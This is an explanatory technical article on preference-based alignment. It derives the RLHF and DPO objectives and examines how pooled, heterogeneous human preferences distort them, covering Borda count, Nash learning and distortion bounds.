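# Multi-objective and conditional alignment methods compared with RLHF and direct preference optimisation

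## How RLHF and DPO learn from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) train a language model on pairs of responses in which somebody has marked the better one. The model gives every possible response to a prompt some probability, and answers by drawing one according to those probabilities. Both methods make responses of the better kind more likely. Developers rely on them for qualities such as tone or tact, which people recognise easily but struggle to write down as rules.

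Researchers first used RLHF in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. It fits a reward model, which scores responses to predict human judgements, and then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. DPO, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons. Both methods are now part of a longer training process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training, which use example answers to instructions, preferences, and tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers of leading models still use DPO and its relatives extensively at the preference stage, mostly because these methods are simple.

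In their usual form, RLHF and DPO reduce the comparisons to one score per response. Multi-objective methods keep a separate score for each criterion, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and trade the scores off using a weight vector, a list of numbers that set how much each criterion counts. Conditional methods put a score, an outcome or a weight vector into the model's input, so that someone can set it when using the model. Much of the mathematics of both families builds on the single-score case.

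### What the data look like

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). It records which response was preferred, but not by how much. A rating scores a single response on a scale, say from 1 to 7. For preference strength, the labeller compares two responses and also marks whether the preferred one is slightly or much better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rankings of several responses, judgements against individual rules, and written critiques. It attributes the popularity of pairs to their simplicity and their natural fit with probabilistic models of choice.

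OpenAI, for example, trained its InstructGPT models with RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model learned only from the rankings, although the contractors also rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions for evaluation, such as whether a response gave harmful advice.

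Many of the judgements no longer come from people. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO-like methods are now synthetic, meaning that a strong AI model picks the winner from other models' outputs. The mathematics is the same whoever does the judging, but the trained model learns the judge's preferences.

### From comparisons to scores

To get from pairs to scores one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength, $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ turns this into

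$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The probability that the first response is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.731 when the first score is higher by 1, 0.881 when it is higher by 2, and 0.982 when it is higher by 4. The difference is the logarithm of the odds that the first response is preferred.

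Suppose, for example, that a user asks how to do a risky electrical repair, and the model has only three possible responses. Response A gives full instructions, B declines, and C gives partial instructions with warnings. The reference model, the model before preference training, produces them with the probabilities below. The scores are invented.

| Response | Reference probability | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
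|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 |

A labeller who judges only helpfulness prefers A to C with probability 0.731, C to B with the same probability, and A to B with probability 0.881. Under Bradley-Terry, any two of these probabilities determine the third because the odds multiply. The odds of A over B (about 7.39 to 1) are the odds of A over C (about 2.72 to 1) times the odds of C over B (also about 2.72 to 1).

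In practice nobody knows the scores, and the reward model has to infer them. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a layer that outputs a single number. They then train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset. If the reward model puts the winner ahead by 1, the pair contributes a loss of 0.313; if it puts the winner behind by 1, the pair contributes 1.313. This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out.

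To see why minimising this loss recovers the right gaps, suppose labellers prefer A to C a fraction $p$ of the time and the reward model predicts $q$. The average loss on that pair is $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q=p$. With $p=0.731$, the fitted gap is therefore 1, which is the true gap. This depends on C winning sometimes. If every recorded label favours A, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap minimises it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that a finite solution exists if every response wins at least one comparison against every other. Real datasets fall far short of this condition, since most prompts have a handful of responses and each pair often has a single label. The reward model compensates by generalising from similar prompts.

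The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings. It assumes that the labeller picks the best response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. Ouyang and colleagues instead broke each ranking into pairs. When they shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step prevented the overfitting.

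### The KL-penalised objective

Given a score, the obvious next step would be to make the model produce the highest-scoring response every time. This goes wrong because a reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and an unconstrained search will find strange responses that it overrates. It would also destroy variety. RLHF therefore charges the model for moving away from the reference model. Writing $\pi$ for the trained model's probabilities and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's, the objective is

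$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term, the KL penalty, is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's responses. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference.

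This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation in Rafailov and colleagues takes only a few lines. Fix a prompt, write $\rho_\pi(x,y)$ for the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and put both terms under one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\,\rho_\pi(x,y)\Big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

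The denominator on the right looks almost like a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to 1. Dividing by its sum fixes that. Define

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ gives

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

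The last term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the optimum is $\pi^*$, which is the reference probability times $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, normalised.

For the three responses, with helpfulness as the score and $\beta=1$, the unnormalised values are $0.5e^2=3.695$ for A, $0.3e^0=0.3$ for B and $0.2e^1=0.544$ for C. Their sum is $Z=4.538$. Dividing each value by $Z$ gives optimal probabilities of 0.814 for A, 0.066 for B and 0.120 for C.

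The optimum has an average score of 1.748 and a penalty of 0.235, which leaves 1.513. This equals $\log Z$, as the derivation requires, and it is higher than the result for either alternative. The reference model scores 1.2 on average with no penalty. A model that always answers A scores 2, but its penalty of $\log(1/0.5)=0.693$ leaves 1.307. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 would raise the probability of A to 0.939, and doubling it to 2 would lower it to 0.683. B keeps some probability however small $\beta$ gets, because the exponential is never zero. A response that the reference model never produces stays at zero probability, whatever its score.

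The formula is exact, but it is impractical to compute for a real language model because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. RLHF instead approaches the optimum by trial and error. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, the trainer subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model towards responses that scored well. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model. For their main models, they also added a third term that rewards predicting ordinary text, to stop the model getting worse at other tasks. The closed-form solution does not cover this term.

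### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO uses the same solution backwards. Instead of asking which model is best for a given score, it asks for which score a given model would be best. Take logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the score, with $\rho_{\pi^*}$ for the log-ratio of the optimum to the reference model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\rho_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ is still there. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same number for both responses in a pair, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their scores. Subtracting one score from the other,

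$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l) = \beta\,\rho_{\pi^*}(x,y_w) + \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\rho_{\pi^*}(x,y_l) - \beta\log Z(x),$$

and the two terms in $Z(x)$ cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that one can read off the two models. Put it into the Bradley-Terry formula, replace the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ with a model $\pi_\theta$ whose parameters $\theta$ one can train, and maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices exactly as for a reward model. The result is the DPO loss:

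$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\rho_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - \beta\,\rho_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\Big)\Big].$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with $r_\phi(x,y)$ replaced by the implicit reward $\beta\,\rho_{\pi_\theta}(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Training requires no sampling, and the only other network it uses is a frozen copy of the reference model.

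At the optimum of the example, the implicit rewards are 0.487 for A, −1.513 for B and −0.513 for C. Each is the helpfulness score minus $\log Z$, which is 1.513, so the gaps between them are still 2 and 1.

Each gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of a pair's winner and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the loser would be preferred. When training starts from the reference model, all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once A's implicit reward exceeds C's by 1, a label favouring A has a weight of 0.269 and a label favouring C has a weight of 0.731. Since 73.1% of the labels for this pair favour A and 26.9% favour C, the updates cancel on average and the gap stops changing.

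In DPO, the margin between two responses depends only on how often labellers prefer each one. Lambert notes that DPO treats every pair alike, even when the labeller could have given more information than which response they preferred. One variant uses this extra information by requiring the preferred response to lead by a minimum margin.

### When the two methods share an optimum

RLHF and DPO reach the same optimum if there are plenty of comparisons for every pair of responses, the labels follow Bradley-Terry, and the reward model and language model are flexible enough to represent anything. RLHF's first stage then recovers the true scores, up to a constant for each prompt, and its second stage arrives at $\pi^*$. DPO's single stage recovers the gaps between implicit rewards, and these determine the model, so it never needs to compute $Z$. In the example, a gap of 1 between A and C makes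 A $(0.5/0.2)\times e = 6.80$ times as likely as C, and a gap of 1 between C and B makes C $(0.2/0.3)\times e = 1.81$ times as likely as B. The only probabilities for A, B and C that have these ratios and add up to 1 are 0.814, 0.066 and 0.120, the same as under RLHF.

Two recent papers state the equivalence more carefully and prove slightly different results. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and exact optimisation, RLHF and DPO both attain the best possible value of the KL-penalised objective if the reward model can represent the true scores and the language model can represent the true optimum. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) show in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, even with limited data, the two methods return the same model if optimisation is exact and the reward model can express exactly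 the same set of score functions as the language model does through its log-probabilities. The version with a reference model also requires that the language model can represent the best solution. Under these conditions, both methods maximise the same likelihood, so training a separate reward model does not change the result. This holds even when the dataset is small or lopsided, though the shared result may then be wrong.

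These are idealisations, and the two methods do come apart in practice when a model cannot represent the optimum or when data run short.

Whether DPO and RLHF are equivalent is disputed even in the ideal case. The optimum adds the score gap, divided by $\beta$, to the reference model's existing lean, so a strong lean can survive. At $\beta=4$, for instance, B would remain more likely than C in the example although people find C more helpful. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the equivalence fails in such cases. But the cancellation above holds whichever response is more likely, and RLHF's optimum favours B too, as the same paper shows. The objection therefore applies more to the objective the two methods share than to the algebra, because a KL-penalised optimum does not guarantee that the preferred response will be the likelier one in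 every pair.

### What the derivation takes for granted

The largest assumption is that each response has one score, the same for everyone. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, call training under this assumption "homogeneous". When the labels come from a varied population, the fitted score doesn't represent any particular person. Gölz and colleagues attribute it to a "mythical user", a single imagined person whose tastes would best explain everyone's choices. Swamy and colleagues use Bradley-Terry for most of their paper, but acknowledge in a footnote that it is not a reasonable assumption for data pooled across raters, and that pooling is unavoidable at scale.

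One score also has to represent every criterion. Ouyang and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflicted, for example when a user asked for something dangerous, but a ranking still has to put one response first. They prioritised helpfulness in the training data, then asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations because they cared most about those criteria. In the three-response example, the label "A beats C" is a sound judgement of helpfulness, but a reward model cannot learn from it that A is more dangerous than C.

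The derivation also assumes that the score gap alone determines how likely a labeller is to prefer one response to the other. Labels are then inconsistent when two responses are close in quality and consistent when they are far apart, regardless of the labeller's haste, the length of the responses or their order on the screen. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how instructions, culture, time pressure and ambiguity all shape the judgement, and how a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, a score gap of about 1.6 would produce that figure if all the labellers shared the same scores and every pair had the same gap. Labellers with firm but differing tastes could also produce it, as could careless ones. Neither the agreement rate alone nor a dataset with one anonymous label per pair is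 enough to distinguish these explanations.

Comparisons determine the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant. Helpfulness scores of 102, 100 and 101 would give the same choice probabilities as 2, 0 and 1. They would also give the same optimum, because the extra factor $e^{100/\beta}$ appears in $Z$ too and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove both facts in general, and show that DPO in effect picks, from each set of scores that differ only by such constants, the one whose normalising constant equals 1. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues instead shifted the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero.

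The constant is harmless for RLHF and DPO, but it means that responses with the same score on two different prompts need not be equally good, and that a response can win every comparison on its prompt and still be bad. Conditional methods that ask a model for a response of a given quality need scores that represent the same quality on every prompt, and pairwise comparisons within a prompt do not provide them.

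## When one score cannot represent people's preferences

Suppose that 60% of the labels comparing responses A and C in the electrical-repair example favour A. Label noise could explain this figure if everyone would prefer A on careful reflection but 40% of the labels are mistakes. Disagreement could also explain it, if 60% of people firmly prefer A, 40% firmly prefer C and nobody makes mistakes. A third possible explanation is that everyone makes the same trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. A is more helpful than C by 1 and less harmless by 1.5, so someone who weights helpfulness at 0.762 and harmlessness at 0.238 prefers A by 0.405 overall. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that person picks A 60% of the time.

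A reward model trained on anonymous labels would fit a reward gap of 0.405 in all three cases, but the developer should respond differently to each. If the labels contain mistakes, those are worth cleaning up. If people disagree, the same clean-up would delete the views of 40% of them. If everyone is making the same trade-off, the small gap is correct.

If the developer asked people a second time, those with firm preferences would repeat their first answer, whereas careless labellers and people facing a close trade-off would contradict themselves 48% of the time. The developer could detect the trade-off by asking about each criterion separately. A would then win 73.1% of helpfulness comparisons and C would win 81.8% of harmlessness comparisons.

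*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows what anonymous labels cannot determine about people's preferences. It defines a person's lean as the probability of choosing one response minus the probability of choosing the other, and allows for ties that the labeller had to break at random. Anonymous labels reveal only the average lean. In a 60/40 split that average is 0.2, but the variance of the lean between people could be anything from 0 to 0.96, and the share of ties anything from 0 to 80%. A "neither" option reveals the ties, and repeat labels from the same people reveal the variance, which is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person changes their answer when labelling the same pair again.

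In the simulations, a rule using only anonymous labels did little better than chance at deciding whether to clean the data, personalise or ask for more information. When labellers were asked some questions again and could answer "neither", a similar rule reliably made the right decision. But the simulated labellers answered each repeated question afresh. Real people may remember their first answer, which would make their preferences look firmer than they are.

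### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the labeller's identity, the criterion they had in mind and a lapse of attention.

In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, labellers compared half of the pairs of responses for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. Merging the halves hides which criterion was used for each pair. Researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on the merged data, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response above a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7% and the merged model for 25.1%. But the harmlessness model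 was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, agreeing with labellers 49.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the merged model.

Distributional preference learning, the proposed remedy, predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, the response itself explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the merged data. The drop is a sign of hidden context. Judging responses by the bottom of their range also made the models more cautious, and in another version it cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. However, a wide range doesn't show why scores vary, because both careless labels and conflicting criteria can widen it.

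### How pooled labels can favour the worse response

Suppose that A is worth 3 more than B to 60% of people, and 6 less than B to the other 40%. On average, A is worth $0.6\times 3-0.4\times 6=-0.6$ relative to B. If each person follows Bradley-Terry with their own scores, the chance that a random person picks A is

$$0.6\,\sigma(3)+0.4\,\sigma(-6)=0.6\times 0.9526+0.4\times 0.0025=0.573.$$

A single Bradley-Terry model fits this with a gap of $\log(0.573/0.427)=0.29$ in A's favour, which has the wrong sign.

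This happens because the logistic curve flattens out at large gaps. People in the minority already choose B 99.75% of the time, so a stronger preference would barely change their choices. If A were worth 60 less than B to them instead of 6 less, the average gap would fall to −22.2, but the pooled probability would only drop from 0.5725 to 0.5715. For small gaps the curve is nearly straight, so the fitted gap is close to the average. Dividing all the gaps in the example by ten gives an average of −0.06 and a fitted gap of −0.054.

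Collecting more anonymous labels would only measure the 0.573 more precisely. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.29 would produce the same labels, and in that population A is better on average. Because the data are identical, no method can pick B for one population and A for the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people always choose the response they score higher, comparisons cannot in general recover the order of average scores. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to people whose choices are partly random, as under Bradley-Terry.

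The error can grow during training. If the reference model gives A and B equally often and the KL penalty has strength $\beta=0.1$, training on the pooled score makes the model answer A 94.9% of the time, whereas training on the average score would make it answer A 0.25% of the time.

It is debatable whether the average is the right target. A gap of 6 means only that someone picks B very consistently, which they might do even if the choice hardly matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But they also describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about grants for low-income students. If trained on those users' labels, the chatbot would learn to leave the grants out, which would seriously harm the few users who need them.

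Shirali and colleagues defend the average partly on technical grounds. Comparisons determine each person's scores only up to an arbitrary added constant, and only weighted sums of those scores rank responses the same way whatever the constants are. A rule that maximises the score of the worst-off person can rank responses differently depending on the constants. The researchers add that the choice of rule is ultimately a social question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

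### The voting rule inside RLHF and DPO

With many responses, pooled training ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating another response $y'$ drawn from those that labellers compare it with:

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big].$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for reward models with hidden context. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research that treats preference training as a form of voting, give a short proof. At the minimum of the reward-model loss, a small change in any one response's score makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

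$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big]=\text{Borda}(y).$$

The fitted scores thus reproduce each response's overall win rate, though not necessarily its win rate against each rival. The left-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so the response with the higher win rate must get the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can give each response any score. Under similar assumptions, Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's implicit rewards rank the responses in the same order.

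If everyone shares one set of scores, Borda count gives the same order as those scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, with enough data, it also matches the order of average scores if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation, independently, to every response. The two orders can differ when hidden context affects some responses more than others.

Borda count favours compromises. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the scores for long and short, and the rest value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative, so DPO gives them the highest implicit reward.

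The ranking also depends on which responses the developer chooses to compare. Shirali and colleagues give two equally common types of people these scores:

| Response | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, response 2 comes first. Raising that share to 4% puts response 1 first, although nobody's preferences have changed. To see how often this could happen, the researchers estimated scores for different groups from their answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the sampling could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of these questions and the top answer for 136. These figures are calculated from survey answers and do not measure how often trained language models change their behaviour.

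Halpern and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which adding paraphrases of one answer can change the scores of unrelated answers. They also note that many developers replace split labels with the majority's choice before training. This changes the voting rule to one that ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes. In the 60/40 example, every label would then favour A, and the data would no longer show the minority's preference.

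### Majority cycles and Nash learning

Borda count always gives a ranking, even when majority preferences go round in a circle. Suppose three people rank A, B and C as follows:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three people compare responses A, B and C. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each response wins half of its comparisons, so a reward model gives them all the same score. RLHF and DPO would then leave the reference model unchanged. If the reference model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then in 53.3% of comparisons people would prefer a model that always answers C to the reference model.

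*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes training a model to do well against the strongest rival model, without first giving each response a score. Writing $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ for the chance that a person prefers a response from model $\pi$ to one from model $\pi'$, and leaving out the KL penalty, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

In the three-person cycle, a model that always gives the same answer loses two-thirds of its comparisons to a rival that gives the answer most people prefer to it. A model that gives each answer a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against any rival, which is the best possible result. In practice, developers approach this solution by training the model against its own earlier versions with a KL penalty, as Halpern and colleagues explain.

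Voting theorists call the solution a maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that the solution stays the same when indifferent labellers pick at random. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the solution is a single response exactly when one response beats every other by majority. In the 60/40 example, A does, so Nash learning without a KL penalty would always answer A. Nash learning can handle cyclic preferences, but its data contain no more information than RLHF's about how strongly people feel.

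Cycles between models can also arise without any disagreement. The Nash learning paper gives an example with a single judge who always prefers the larger number. One model picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first model beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine.

### How much average utility a method can lose

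Gölz and colleagues measure the damage from pooling people's preferences with a quantity they call distortion. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility of the trained model. A distortion of 1 means the trained model always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it could achieve as little as half of that. If the trained model must stay within a given KL divergence of the reference model, the best model it is compared with must stay within the same limit.

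Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y_1)-u(y_2)))$. The constant $\eta$ says how reliably people choose what they like better. (Gölz and colleagues write it as $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) The bounds, for unlimited data, use

$$\kappa=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large.

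| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least $\kappa$ | At least $\kappa$ |
| Nash learning | $\kappa$ | $\kappa$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $\eta$ for large $\eta$, at most $\kappa^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$ |

If people choose their favourite response over their least favourite 99% of the time, $\eta$ is about 4.6 and $\kappa$ is 2.34. Nash learning then guarantees at least 43% of the best possible average utility, and RLHF without a KL limit at least 18%.

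The lower bound for all methods works like the 60/40 example. A small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from the rest. The majority gets nothing from the special response and a tiny amount from each of the others. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that every comparison splits 50/50. The labels then give no information about which response is special, so a method can only guess.

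RLHF does much worse with a KL limit because the responses people compare may differ from those the model can give. In the example behind the exponential bound, nearly all comparisons involve a popular response that the reference model almost never produces. The KL limit keeps that response rare, so training effectively just shifts the model between two others. One gives most people a little utility, while the other is valuable only to a tiny minority. Both usually lose to the popular response, but the minority's favourite loses slightly less often, so RLHF gives it the higher score. The trained model then produces it almost every time, although the other response has far higher average utility.

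That example requires a large mismatch between the sampled responses and the reference model. As of the 2025 paper, nobody had established an upper bound on RLHF's distortion under a KL limit when developers draw both responses in each pair independently from the reference model. If the two responses are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed $\eta$. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee in all these settings.

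These are worst cases, so they do not show how much utility ordinary training loses. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up, co-written by Haghtalab, with the subtitle *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

### Do several criteria solve disagreement?

Separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness can represent people with different preferences if everyone agrees on how helpful and harmless each response is, people differ only in the weights they give these criteria, and the developer knows those weights. In the electrical-repair example, A's combined score is 0.75 higher than C's for someone who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9, but 1 lower for someone who gives it 0.2. With both scores and the user's weight, a developer could serve either person. A developer who needs one model for everybody could use the average weight, which gives the average of people's combined scores.

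But people may also disagree about the criteria themselves. An electrician might think refusing is more dangerous than giving instructions, because the user will attempt the repair anyway. Harmlessness labels would then come from people who score harmlessness differently. If 60% of them scored A as 3 points more harmless than B and 40% scored it as 6 points less harmless, the harmlessness model would make the same mistake as the single-score model.

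Weights can also misdescribe how people decide. Someone might reject any response above a certain level of danger, however helpful it is, and no fixed weight reproduces that rule across all responses.

Even when weights correctly describe people's preferences, the developer has to learn them. Halpern and colleagues review results for people whose preferences are weighted sums of known features. With one comparison per person, a developer cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how preferences vary across the population, but not to identify a particular user's weights.

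### What annotator identities make possible

Records of who gave each label provide some of the missing information, even if the developer wants a single model for everyone. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to correct DPO. If $\Delta_u$ is the score gap for a person of type $u$ and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap, the pooled probability is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u).$$

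Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. The second depends on how much people's gaps vary, which can be estimated from repeated labels but not from anonymous ones. In the 60/40 example, where the true average gap is −0.6, the first term alone gives A a win rate of 35.4%, but the actual rate is 57.3%. Adding the second term, with a variance of 19.44, gives an impossible 100.2%, because the approximation is inaccurate when people's gaps vary this much. In a simulation with 40 possible responses, however, adding the second term moved DPO towards the model with the highest average reward, and it worked better when the researchers made the correction stronger than they had derived in theory.

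If the developer can get a label from every type of person on every pair, an exact method exists. For equally common types who follow Bradley-Terry,

$$\frac{P(\text{all prefer A})}{P(\text{all prefer B})}=\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=e^{\sum_u\Delta_u}.$$

Dividing the log-odds among unanimous pairs by the number of types therefore gives the average gap. A modified DPO loss can learn from these pairs alone. In the 60/40 example, suppose there are five types, three with a gap of 3 and two with a gap of −6. The gaps sum to −3, and dividing by five gives the correct average of −0.6.

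However, the method discards every round of labelling in which the five types disagree, and all five would agree only about once in 9,000 rounds. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of DPO's general form that reliably finds the best model for the average must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

They also tested the exact method on the language model Llama-3-8B, with simulated people who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Compared with training on anonymous labels, it raised agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model. But they kept drawing simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the work of collecting those labels.

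A more practical option is to train a reward model for each type, average their scores, and use the averages to relabel the data for DPO. This uses all the labels, but the developer has to train and store several reward models and know each labeller's type. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) tried to discover the types from the labels of 21 people who had compared text summaries. One reward model for everyone predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, and separate models for two clusters of labellers predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence that clustering helps.

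Knowing labellers' groups can help more if the model may give different people different answers. In the 60/40 example, the best single answer is B. Giving A to the 60% who prefer it and B to everyone else is worth 1.8 more per person on average than giving everyone B. To do this, the developer must know each user's group as well as each labeller's.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, study users who belong to known groups, which may overlap. Their algorithm needs one comparison per person, and with enough data it gives every group the bound $\kappa$, measured against the best single policy for that group. The guarantee can be much better when a group's members share a favourite response. Small groups need a larger total sample, because the error depends on how many of the sampled people belong to the group. The researchers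 tested the algorithm on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning for the whole population.

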